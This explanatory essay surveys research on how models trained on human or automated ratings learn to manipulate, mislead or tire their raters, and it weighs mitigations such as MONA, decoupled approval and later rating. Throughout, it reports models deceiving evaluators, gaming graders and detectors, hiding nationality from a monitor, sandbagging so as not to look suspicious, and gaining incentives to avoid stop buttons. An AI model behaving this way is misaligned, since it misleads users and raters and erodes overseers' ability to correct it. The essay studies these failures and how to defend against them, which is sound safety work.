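The behaviour is also hard to find. If a model misbehaves in 2% of conversations, a reviewer who reads 50 at random has a 36% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Williams and colleagues found that models trained with a user group in which 2% were gameable scored about the same as before training on standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language. The researchers compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular cue, although here ordinary training created the cue, without an attacker.

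The simulation made targeting easier than it would be with real people, because it tied a user's ratings closely to a described personality. A real person who is lonely and depends on a chatbot may still press thumbs down when it encourages them to drink. But a real chatbot may have far more information about a user than a few lines of background, especially if it can access earlier conversations.

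Paid raters are less exposed to targeting. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the person who will score its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Raters lose some of this protection when they chat with the model themselves, because they reveal something about who they are.

The researchers also asked a model trained with 10% gameable users to write out its reasoning before answering. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and often showed a willingness to deceive people for their supposed benefit. The training hadn't rewarded any written reasoning, so the model's new habits had apparently carried over to how it justified its answers. Someone who checks such reasoning for openly hostile plans would miss most of these cases. Written reasoning may also differ from the process that produced the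 answer, so it doesn't prove that the model intended to manipulate anyone.

### When safety data and automated judges backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing examples of safe behaviour into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the training data. But it improved the models' scores on the standard tests, so a company relying on those tests could have concluded that the problem was going away.

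The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini judge conversations and remove harmful ones before training. One version gave the judge a general instruction to look for harm, and another gave it a written set of principles. A third rated harm from 1 to 5 and removed anything above 2. A fourth used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. These filters often helped, but none was clearly best, and combining their advantages didn't reliably improve the results further.

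In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. This is arguably worse for users, because they will eventually discover a false confirmation but may never suspect that the booking tool failed if they have been persuaded not to take the trip.

The filters failed for different reasons in different settings. In the therapy and political conversations, the judge caught and removed most of the harmful answers, but the model learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking and advice conversations, the judge often missed the subtler harm. A current model would probably judge better than GPT-4o-mini, but training that rewards misleading answers will still favour whichever ones the judge misses, just as the Road Runner agent found a way to die that its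 Blocker didn't recognize.

### Real evaluators with three minutes per question

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that models can mislead real people too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, they had people judge answers from models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They recruited 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, for a reading task, and 10 engineering and computer science students for a programming task. The evaluators didn't know which version of the model had written an answer.

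In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take roughly 15 minutes to read, so evaluators had to rely heavily on searching the text and on the model's argument. In the programming task, evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Each task used 250 questions.

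The researchers trained two versions of the reading model. One learned from a reward model built on people's judgements of similar answers, and the other from a general reward model built on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different chatbots.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
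| Reading, judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena comparisons | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | Rose by 18.3 points |

The models' true accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time. Their error rate rose by far more than their approval did, so the model's arguments had led them to reject more correct answers as well as accept more wrong ones.

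The mistakes also cost evaluators money. In the reading task, they earned $3 for each correct judgement and $1.50 for each wrong one. At the error rates in the first row, an evaluator would earn about $2.36 per answer judging only the original model's answers and about $2.12, or 10% less, judging only the trained model's. A company that pays raters for accuracy can therefore end up paying them less because a model misled them.

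After training, the reading model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and arguments with subtle causal errors. The programming model wrote wrong programs that passed all the evaluators' tests. Its programs also contained fewer of the errors people usually check for and were harder to read. This behavior had the effect of deceiving evaluators, although the researchers never set out to produce it and didn't need to assume that the models intended to deceive.

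The programming result depends partly on how the researchers defined the reward. They found that evaluators wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. This gave the model no reward for getting the hard cases right. The reward did resemble real judgements, since it correlated with evaluators' judgements almost as well as those judgements correlated with each other (0.59 and 0.63). Still, the Chatbot Arena result is more worrying, because it came from an ordinary source of human preferences that many developers already used.

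The model in this experiment learned from a fixed reward, so the evaluators' judgements didn't change it and it couldn't adapt to these particular people. It learned to exploit weaknesses in that reward, and some of the same tricks worked on people. A frozen reward model therefore doesn't protect people who later judge the system's work. In online training, their mistaken approval would become part of the next update.

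The three-minute limit probably made people easier to mislead. Wen and colleagues chose it to reflect how people often evaluate chatbots. The study doesn't show how well the same people would do with an hour.

The researchers also tried to detect the misleading answers with a probe, a simple program that checks for telltale patterns inside a model. The probe scored 99.3% on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when given a certain cue (guessing would score 50%). But it did no better than chance on the models in this study. A probe that detects deliberately trained deception may therefore miss deception that arises from ordinary training.

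### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI said the updated model tried to please users through flattery, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company acknowledged that this could endanger people's mental health or encourage risky behaviour.

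The first explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives more detail. The reward from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the influence of the other reward models. Before the launch, some testers felt the model was slightly off, but they had instructions to focus on tone and style, and nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update partly because it did well in A/B tests, in which different groups of users try different versions.

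Users' approval therefore influenced both the model's training and the decision whether to release it. The A/B test was hardly an independent check, because a model that has learned to please users will probably please them in the test too. The test also resembles the selection step in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, where software copied the agents with the best scores.

This is the company's own diagnosis of a single release, so it is weaker evidence about the cause than a controlled experiment. But it shows that sycophancy can get past a large company's tests and reach the public. The model flattered people and played on their emotions. Urging someone to act on impulse is not by itself pressure as the term is used here.

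OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people soon tire of, but it wouldn't protect someone like Alice, who stays satisfied.

### Whether models seek the grader's approval

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a model follows what it believes its grader rewards. It uses the same method as the promise-keeping test of OpenAI's o3 model, but applies it more generally.

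The researchers began with harmless questions of programming style. In Python, a programmer can build a list with a loop or with a more compact expression called a list comprehension. As in the promise test, two copies of a model learned opposite beliefs from invented documents. The first learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and OpenAI's leadership prefers loops, and the second learned the reverse. The researchers then measured

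grader gap = comprehension rate of the first copy − comprehension rate of the second copy

Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%. The gap is 50 percentage points, so the model tends to follow the grader. If it followed the leadership instead, the gap would be negative. Comparing two authorities also rules out the simpler explanation that reading about comprehensions makes a model use them more.

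Telling the model about the grader in an ordinary prompt works less well, because models may recognize the test. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader's and the user's wishes as a test and wrote code in the user's preferred style. Such a model could look loyal to users because it expects loyalty to score well.

Højmark and colleagues measured the gap for three style habits across 14 sets of coding tasks. It tended to grow over o3's training, though more strongly on some tasks than others. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. The late versions were more sensitive to the grader in particular, and often favoured its preferences over those of users.

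In the promise test, the late version broke its promise about as often when it believed that the grader rewards finishing the task as it had before seeing any documents. Believing that the grader rewards honesty changed the rate more. So the late version mostly broke its promise by default and kept it when honesty seemed likely to be rewarded. A second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator, gave a similar pattern. Both tests measure deception, but the people the model deceived were fictional.

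A user asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt suggested that a grader would reward even numbers. The model reasoned about this suggestion and answered 4.

To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, each to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests. Its average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5, showed a much smaller change, which matched Redwood's view that it had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

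A model needs information about what the program checks to satisfy an automated grader like the one in these tests, and influencing a person also requires some ability to predict what that person will notice or believe.

There are some signs that models can deceive whoever might check their work. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documentation of its Claude Mythos model, which had gained unauthorized access to the correct answers in a test. The model deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This single case doesn't show how common such deception is or whether training on ratings caused it.

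Testing for such behaviour is also getting harder. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes models that reason at length about how someone might be grading or overseeing them. By the end of training focused on capabilities, this reasoning was sometimes so elaborate that the researchers couldn't easily tell whether a model thought it was in a test. A model can also guess wrongly, for instance by recognizing an alignment test but concluding that it rewards following every instruction, including dangerous ones.

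The negative result that vigji got with Olmo 3 doesn't contradict the o3 results, because the two models had different training.

Trait Selection Decomposition, a method from Apollo Research for measuring training pressures, could help explain such differences. Teun van der Weij and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested their method on several models. It predicts that with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

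According to the simpler model in *Physics of RL*, sufficiently varied training can make reasoning about reward dominant even if it is very rare at the start, but the rarer it is, the more variety this takes. If both frameworks are right, a company that trains a model on a wide range of tasks should test it more often for reward-seeking. Neither framework shows that such a model would exploit people. A company could use the same kind of measurement for traits that affect raters. For example, it could track whether flattering or hard-to-check answers become more common and how much better they score.

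### What is missing on pressure and fatigue

None of these results shows a model that learned to pressure or tire a real trainer, though such behavior would have been hard to detect in these experiments. Williams and colleagues' simulated users could dislike an answer, but they couldn't get tired, and their conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. In the earlier invented example, the assistant benefited from exhausting a tired rater only after eight answers. Training on conversations of one or two exchanges gives a model no reward for wearing someone down to benefit later.

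The researchers tried rewarding behaviour over as many as ten steps. Harmful behaviour didn't increase much compared with the shorter conversations, but the training was unstable, so they suspect their method wasn't good enough at learning over longer periods. The result doesn't establish that longer conversations are safe.

A chatbot could get better ratings immediately by pressuring users, for instance by making them feel guilty about giving a thumbs down. The models had some opportunity to learn this, but Williams and colleagues don't list it among the main behaviours they found. Their simulated users responded to flattery and false reassurance, which may have been easier ways to get a good rating. Real users might respond differently to being made to feel guilty.

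Some of the learned behaviour would probably also tire people as a side effect. The booking chatbot that kept asking for details after the tool had failed would waste a real customer's time. The less readable programs in Wen and colleagues' study probably took more effort to check, although evaluators had at most ten minutes for each. Wen and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Singhal and colleagues in which training on upvotes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange produced longer but worse answers. Reading such answers all day is more work for a rater and produces less useful results.

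To find out whether a model has learned to tire people, researchers would need to follow the same raters through whole sessions. Half could rate answers from the model before training and half from the trained version, with known faults hidden among the answers. If the second group slowed down more than the first and missed more faults as the session went on, the model would be tiring them. To show that it had learned this because it was rewarded, the researchers would also need to train a comparison model with a new rater for every answer, so that the model would gain nothing later from tiring a rater.

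## Training methods that reduce the gain from influencing raters

If a new rater judges each answer, a model can't benefit later from having tired an earlier rater. Developers can also change how training uses the ratings, so that a model gets less reward for influencing a rater even when the influence works. In Everitt and colleagues' diagrams, an agent can gain by influencing its trainer only if a causal chain runs from its action, through the trainer, to its reward. Researchers have proposed breaking that chain in several places. Breaking it removes the reward for influencing people, but a model can still tire or mislead them by accident.

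### Rewarding what the person would have said anyway

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate one solution with an envelope. If an agent has to maximise whatever reward someone writes in the envelope over the next hour, it can write the reward itself. If it instead has to maximise the reward that would have been in the envelope had nobody switched it on, it gains nothing by writing one, because what it writes is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

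To use this counterfactual reward in training, a designer chooses a fixed default policy, such as always giving a plain answer. Software then works out what the trainer would have said if the agent had followed that policy, and rewards the agent by that standard whatever it actually does. In a possible world w, the probability that R is the right reward function is

Σ P(h | default policy, w) × P(R | h)

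where the sum runs over all histories h. The agent's real actions don't appear in the formula, so they can't change the result. This makes the learning process uninfluenceable.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the method in a small grid world. Money lies just north of the agent and a stethoscope just south. The money is worth 10 if banker is the right career, the stethoscope is worth 1 if doctor is the right one, and each step costs 0.1. The father stands one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. The standard agent counts both careers as half right until it asks a parent, then adopts the first answer it gets. Under the default policy, the agent would walk straight to the mother, so the counterfactual agent always treats her answer as correct.

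| What the parents would say | Standard agent | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent | Its true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | Takes the money at once | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Avoids both parents and takes the money | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope at once | 0.9 |
| Any combination, all equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | Asks the mother | 5.0 |
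| Both say the same, either career equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | Asks the father | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent has already learned from practice what the mother will say, but her answer counts only after it asks, so it makes a pointless trip. In the second, it would lose the half-share of the banker's reward by asking, so it stays away from both parents. A coding assistant could similarly avoid asking a question if the answer might mean more work.

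These results depend partly on the researchers' decision to count the mother's answer as correct because the default policy asks her. If the father had been right, the standard agent would have done better in the third case. The method therefore protects a trainer's judgement only if the designer has chosen a sensible default.

It also leaves little room for changing one's mind, because the designer has to settle everything in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". A chatbot company could approximate the method by learning from people who had seen only default answers. But those people would never have rated the model's new behaviour, so the company would have to predict their ratings, and the model could exploit mistakes in the predictions.

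### Asking about one action while carrying out another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that still relies on the real trainer but changes which action the trainer scores. At each step, software draws two actions independently from the agent's policy. The agent carries out one, and the trainer scores the other. Training uses the score only to make the scored action more or less likely.

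Suppose a cleaning robot can either mop or compliment its owner. The owner would normally give mopping a score of 1 and a compliment 0, but a compliment puts them in such a good mood that they add 5 to the next score they give. In ordinary training, mopping gets 1 and a compliment gets 5, so the robot learns to stop mopping. The table shows what happens with decoupled approval.

| Robot's action | Action the owner scores | Score |
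|---|---|---|
| Mops | Mopping | 1 |
| Mops | Compliment | 0 |
| Pays a compliment | Mopping | 6 |
| Pays a compliment | Compliment | 5 |

If the robot chooses each action half the time, mopping scores 3.5 on average and compliments score 2.5. If it gives compliments 90% of the time, the averages rise to 5.5 and 4.5. Mopping always averages 1 point more, because the good mood raises both scores equally.

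Uesato and colleagues prove this for any number of actions. With k as the scored action, the average update to the policy is

update without influence + average influence × average of ∇ log π(k)

The last term is the direction in which training pushes the policy to make k more likely. Making one action more likely makes the others less likely, so these pushes average to zero and the influence disappears from the average update. Individual updates still vary more than they would without the influence.

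The researchers tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks records the feedback the agent receives, so the agent can change that feedback by moving a block.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return from apples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty when a detector spots tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
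| Approval of the action carried out | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward the agent can't change | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with a secure reward gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate was presumably accidental. Decoupled approval matched that rate. Most of the improvement came from replacing ordinary rewards with approval that the agent pursued one step at a time. Decoupling then cut tampering from 18% to 6%, or from 26% to 12% with a different learning algorithm.

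The detector failed much as the automated judges did in Williams and colleagues' experiments. It caught an agent that hadn't trained against it, but an agent that had trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered without triggering the detector in 46% of episodes.

A program that already knew how to do the task gave the approval, and no people took part. Training took about 100 million steps, far more than anyone could score. A human trainer would also have to judge actions without seeing their results.

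The method can fail when an action raises only its own score. Suppose that whenever the robot compliments its owner, it also argues that compliments matter more than clean floors. This adds 5 to the owner's score for compliments but nothing to their score for mopping, which stays at 1. The average score for compliments is then 5 times the fraction of the time the robot gives them, so training favours compliments once the robot gives them more than 20% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method can still work if such actions are rare enough.

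This problem is worse for chatbots. An owner can judge the idea of mopping without watching the robot do it, but a rater has to read an answer to score it. The answer can then persuade the rater even if the chatbot never sends it to anyone else.

### Immediate rewards and far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, keep the trainer's judgement of each action but stop later rewards from affecting how the model learns from it. The name stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". After each step, an overseer scores how useful it seems for the rest of the task. The model learns to choose the action a in state s that maximises

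immediate reward(s,a) + approval(s,a)

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards from all later steps. MONA does not, so any planning ahead has to come from the overseer, much as TAMER leaves it to the trainer. An action therefore gets no credit for later rewards that result from changing the trainer's state, and the coding assistant in the earlier example would gain nothing by tiring its rater.

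Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings, two of them with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one, the model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, earning rewards for correct tests and for passing them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests that bad programs could pass. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but did better on a separate set of good ones.

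In another experiment, the model first summarized a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from that summary. The researchers had made up the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. After ordinary training, the model conveyed nationality through the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and those of an otherwise identical English teacher with suspicion. With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference, and the model did about as well as possible without using nationality.

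The monitor apparently didn't cause the model to hide nationality in the tone, because the model still did so in one run where the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them. This suggests that a model can learn to hide information from a reviewer even when the reviewer would have rewarded stating it openly.

The third setting was a grid world in which a camera ends the game when it detects a box falling into a hole. An agent can score twice by first pushing a box in front of the camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports exact figures from the data released with the original study. The ordinary agent cheated by blocking the camera in 91.5% of attempts. The MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9% of attempts.

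That agent had perfect approval, calculated from a known good policy. Heath replaced it with approval from a learned model, as a company would have to do. The best version still never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for about 1,500 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original study, and most of Heath's results come from single runs. An agent that usually fails has little chance to cheat, so the result doesn't show that learned approval is safe.

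Approval must not depend on an action's outcome. Farquhar and colleagues tried basing it on the loan decisions that a frozen copy of the model made from each summary. The model started smuggling the applicant's nationality into its summaries again, because this led to better decisions and so earned more approval.

MONA can't teach a strategy whose value the overseer doesn't see in advance, such as AlphaGo's move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder at first. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, except where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. A system trained on tired or trusting raters may be one of these exceptions.

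The MONA paper acknowledges that the method does nothing about a single action that scores well but shouldn't. The model still gains by flattering the overseer who is about to score it. The length of a step therefore matters. If a whole conversation counts as one step, a chatbot can wear someone down at the start and benefit from it at the end. Developers also have to check that the training really makes a model myopic, as Krueger and colleagues showed with Q-learning agents.

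### Planning as if the person wouldn't change

A company may want a system that plans ahead about some things but not about people's feelings or beliefs. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a robot hurrying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1, and the short route earns 10 but has a person standing on it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short route.

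Their method calculates the reward of each plan as if the person's position developed as it would have under a default action:

value of a = expected reward if the agent does a, but the person's state develops as under the default

If the default leaves the person on the path, pushing them into the river doesn't make the short way any more valuable, so the robot goes the long way round. If someone else knocks the person in, the robot takes the short way and has no reason to help them out.

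Counterfactual reward and decoupled approval can be seen as versions of this method. Each requires the designer to estimate how the person would have changed under a default policy. The researchers suggest simulating that policy, assuming a simple rule for how people change, or assuming that they don't change. Experiments alone can't show what would have happened over several steps, so the estimate always depends on assumptions.

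Farquhar and colleagues tested all three options in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender. The simulated readers' interests drifted more slowly than with ordinary training, the recommendations stayed about as accurate, and training took less than 15% longer. But interests drifted even when the recommendations were random, because the readers came to like whatever they saw.

The method is therefore safe only if a system with no incentive to change people is unlikely to harm them. Farquhar and colleagues think this may be true of political beliefs, which already withstand influence from many directions. It isn't true of fatigue, because reading long answers tires a rater whether or not the model is rewarded for it. A path-specific objective could remove the reward for exhausting people, but the rater would still need breaks.

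### Penalising changes in what people want

A penalty can discourage both the changes a system causes in people by accident and those it benefits from. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, train a recommender to maximise the sum of three scores. The first is how much users like its choices now. The other two are how much they would have liked the same choices with their original tastes, and with the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. The recommender therefore loses reward if it leads people to like things they otherwise wouldn't.

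The table gives average totals for simulated users.

| Whose tastes judge the choices | Ordinary long-term training | Training with all three scores |
|---|---|---|
| The user's current tastes | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The tastes they started with | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| The tastes they would have had with random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The new recommender did about 30% worse when judged by its users' current tastes. The large rise in the sum is less impressive because the system was trained to maximise that sum. But the rise does show that a recommender can learn to satisfy people without changing them so much. The system learned this from a model of users built only from records of past choices, which real companies have.

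To build that model, the researchers had to make assumptions about how people's choices reflect their tastes. They also designed the simulation so that the system would gain from manipulation. A real company could compare users of its system with a group that sees randomly chosen content, but that group would get a worse service.

The penalty applies to good changes as well as bad ones. If someone learned from a coding assistant to prefer well-tested programs, the assistant would lose reward, because random answers wouldn't have caused that change. The method is better suited to companies that want to avoid shifting political opinions than to companies that teach.

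### Rating after the outcome is known

The simplest change is to ask for the rating later. For example, a traveller who rated Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot at the airport would know that the booking had failed.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested having raters judge a chatbot's shopping advice after seeing a simulated outcome. A language model simulates what the customer buys and whether it meets their needs, because waiting for real outcomes would be slow and could harm people. The simulation of the outcome doesn't use the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot can't improve the outcome by exaggerating, and its answers can't earn a higher score by raising the rater's expectations.

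The same language model gave the ratings used in training. The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with help from either a chatbot trained on immediate ratings or one trained on ratings given after the simulated outcome.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
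| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The value was −1 for a product that didn't meet the person's requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest price. Right after the conversation, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, although one led to far worse decisions. A company that compared them only by immediate satisfaction would have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

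This is the strongest evidence for any of these methods because real people made the decisions. But the purchases were pretend, the requirement was easy to check, and the chatbots' replies were written in advance. People who didn't buy anything got no new information before their second rating, so later rating would do little about a chatbot that hides a broken booking tool by talking people out of their trip. It also wouldn't help someone like Alice, who is happy with the outcome.

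Later rating conflicts with MONA, which requires approval not to depend on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues argue that judging by outcomes is more dangerous for future systems, because it rewards multi-step schemes like the smuggled nationality. Liang and colleagues' results show that judging by first impressions is already harmful. Later rating is probably better for a single piece of advice whose outcome the model can't fake, while judging each step as it comes is probably better for a long series of actions that could affect the evidence.

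Collecting ratings in batches is a weaker measure. If a company updates its model once a week, the model can't adapt to a rater during a session, and staff have time to discard ratings from tired people. But ratings the model gained by flattery are still in the batch, and training on them rewards flattery as much as an immediate update would.

### Using raters the model hasn't affected

A company can also have someone else read the conversation and rate it. If a chatbot has worn down a customer over two hours or made them feel guilty about giving a low score, a fresh rater doesn't share the fatigue and probably feels less guilt. In the coding assistant example, an alert rater catches 90% of hidden faults, so the assistant loses an average of 1.7 per fault however tired the customer is.

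However, the outside rater knows less about what the customer needed and may also believe the same false claims. Liang and colleagues point out that a separate rater's expectations still depend on what the AI system wrote. A company can reduce this dependence by showing the rater only the finished program and its test results, without the assistant's explanation.

Rotating raters works less well if the same people keep coming back. If ten raters take turns and the assistant exhausts one who never recovers, it gets its extra 0.1 only on every tenth answer. With a discount factor of 0.9, the assistant loses about 0.45 by exhausting that rater. With a factor of 0.99, it still gains about 0.45, compared with 9.4 when one person rates everything. Rotation therefore has to give raters time to recover.

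The recommender experiment shows a similar weakness. Krueger and colleagues rotated their recommenders among groups of users, but each recommender regularly returned to the same groups. Farquhar and colleagues explain that such rotation weakens but doesn't remove the incentive to change users. In their own test, rotation slowed the drift in users' interests at first. But it also made the recommenders more accurate, and better recommendations eventually caused more drift than ordinary training did.

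Rotation is more effective if the model can't tell who is rating it or how tired they are. The assistant gains by hiding faults only from tired raters. If one rater in ten is tired and the assistant can't tell which, hiding a fault earns it an average of

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × (−1.7) = −1.52

Hiding faults would produce a gain only if more than 94% of the raters were tired. Similarly, the model in Williams and colleagues' experiments could limit its encouragement to the 2% of users who were exploitable because it could recognize them. Removing names and stored profiles would make recognizing such users harder, but people also reveal a lot through what they write. A chatbot also can't give good advice to someone trying to stop drinking if it can't detect that they are.

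### Slower corrections and less personal help

This separation makes some of the goals of online training harder to achieve. A household robot has to learn whether its owner minds a wet carpet, which a stranger can't tell it. If training waits a month for outcomes, a chatbot that starts giving dangerous advice can continue for a month. Companies can avoid part of this problem by treating a complaint as a reason to stop or restrict the system at once, while leaving the complaint out of training until someone has checked it. A robot's stop button should also work immediately, even if the robot doesn't learn from it until later.

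Separation also can't protect raters from being misled by the answer they are judging. The people in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment hadn't trained the model they were judging, but its arguments still led them to approve many more wrong answers. One persuasive argument was enough to mislead them, without the model having to tire them, learn who they were or plan ahead.

For such cases, *MONA* (Farquhar and colleagues) recommends making each step small enough for people to judge accurately. For a reading task, this could mean asking the model for one claim at a time, with the passage that supports it, and giving the rater time to read that passage. Each rating would take longer, and the company would get fewer of them.

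## Consent, working conditions and legal protection for trainers

Giving raters more time for each answer helps them only if their pay doesn't depend on speed. A rater paid 25 cents per rating earns $15 an hour by completing 60 ratings, but only $5 if careful checking cuts that to 20. That gives them a strong reason to skip checks and breaks. This pressure comes from the employer, and changing how the system learns wouldn't remove it.

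To take part freely, trainers need to know that the system learns from them and may try to influence them. They also need a stop control that works whatever the system does, and they need to be able to use it without losing pay.

### What trainers should know beforehand

A notice before a robot session could be this short: "The robot changes when you correct it. It may move in ways nobody has seen before. It may also seem upset or ask you to continue. You can ignore that and stop at any time, and we will still pay you for the whole session."

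In Knox and colleagues' Tetris experiment, students who knew they were teaching did about as well as those who didn't. This may reassure a company worried that people who know they are teaching will give worse feedback.

To measure how well the results supported "no difference", the researchers calculated a Bayes factor:

B = probability of the results if there is no difference / probability of the results if there is one

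The Bayes factor (B) in favour of no difference was 4.67 for the amount of feedback and 4.28 for how well the agents learned to play. Someone who initially thought a difference was as likely as no difference should now be about 80% confident that there is none. This moderate support counts more against a large effect than a small one, because the calculation gave considerable weight to large differences. Knox and colleagues conclude that honesty benefits both the trainer and the agent's performance.

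The students were told that they were teaching the agent, but not that it might try to influence them. Warning raters about this could make them too suspicious of good answers. A company could test this by warning half its raters and comparing how the two groups score answers already known to be right or wrong.

### An AI persuasion experiment without consent

Over about four months, University of Zurich researchers used AI-run accounts to post 1,783 comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The researchers gave the forum's users no notice. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* explains that they measured success in "deltas", the symbols that users award to comments that change their view. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment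 on Reddit Users* reports that the accounts' invented identities included a sexual assault survivor and a trauma counsellor.

For some comments, a second model first guessed the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. Other comments came from a model fine-tuned on older comments that had won deltas. Forum members had therefore unknowingly helped train a system that was then used, also without their knowledge, to try to persuade them.

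The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reports that the forum's moderators called the experiment "psychological manipulation". The moderators learned of it only after it had ended, and the forum's rules ban undisclosed AI. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment morally and legally wrong. The researchers said that they had ethics approval, that they wanted to study the dangers of persuasive AI, and that the benefits outweighed the risks.

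The defence is partly reasonable, because people may respond differently to a comment they know comes from an AI, so a fully open test would have been less realistic. But the researchers could have recruited volunteers who agreed that some replies over the next few months might come from AI, then told them afterwards which ones had. This would have lost some realism but given people a choice. A member of the research team checked the comments for harmful content, but that couldn't replace the users' consent.

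Users also could not have protected themselves by spotting the bots. iAfrica reports that, according to a draft of the findings, the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, and no user voiced a suspicion that AI had written them. The researchers also falsely told the AI that users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data". A model usually can't check such a statement, so its compliance is not evidence that anyone consented.

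The ethics review didn't prevent the Reddit experiment. The university's ethics committee had warned that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its advice wasn't legally binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval but gave the principal investigator a warning. The researchers then decided not to publish, which removed much of the benefit they had used to justify the experiment. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* adds that the university promised stricter reviews and coordination with online communities before future studies.

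### A stop the system can't influence

A stop control has to work independently of the part of the system that learns. On a robot arm, the button should trigger the stop through a circuit that the learned policy can't change. In a chat, the app should close the conversation and show a fixed message, without letting the model reply again.

The reward recorded for a stopped attempt also affects what a robot learns. If the robot's expected reward for finishing its current attempt is 0.6 and the software records a stopped attempt as 0, each stop reduces the expected reward by 0.6. Training then reinforces behaviour that makes stops rarer, which could include moving more safely but also blocking the trainer's way to the stop button.

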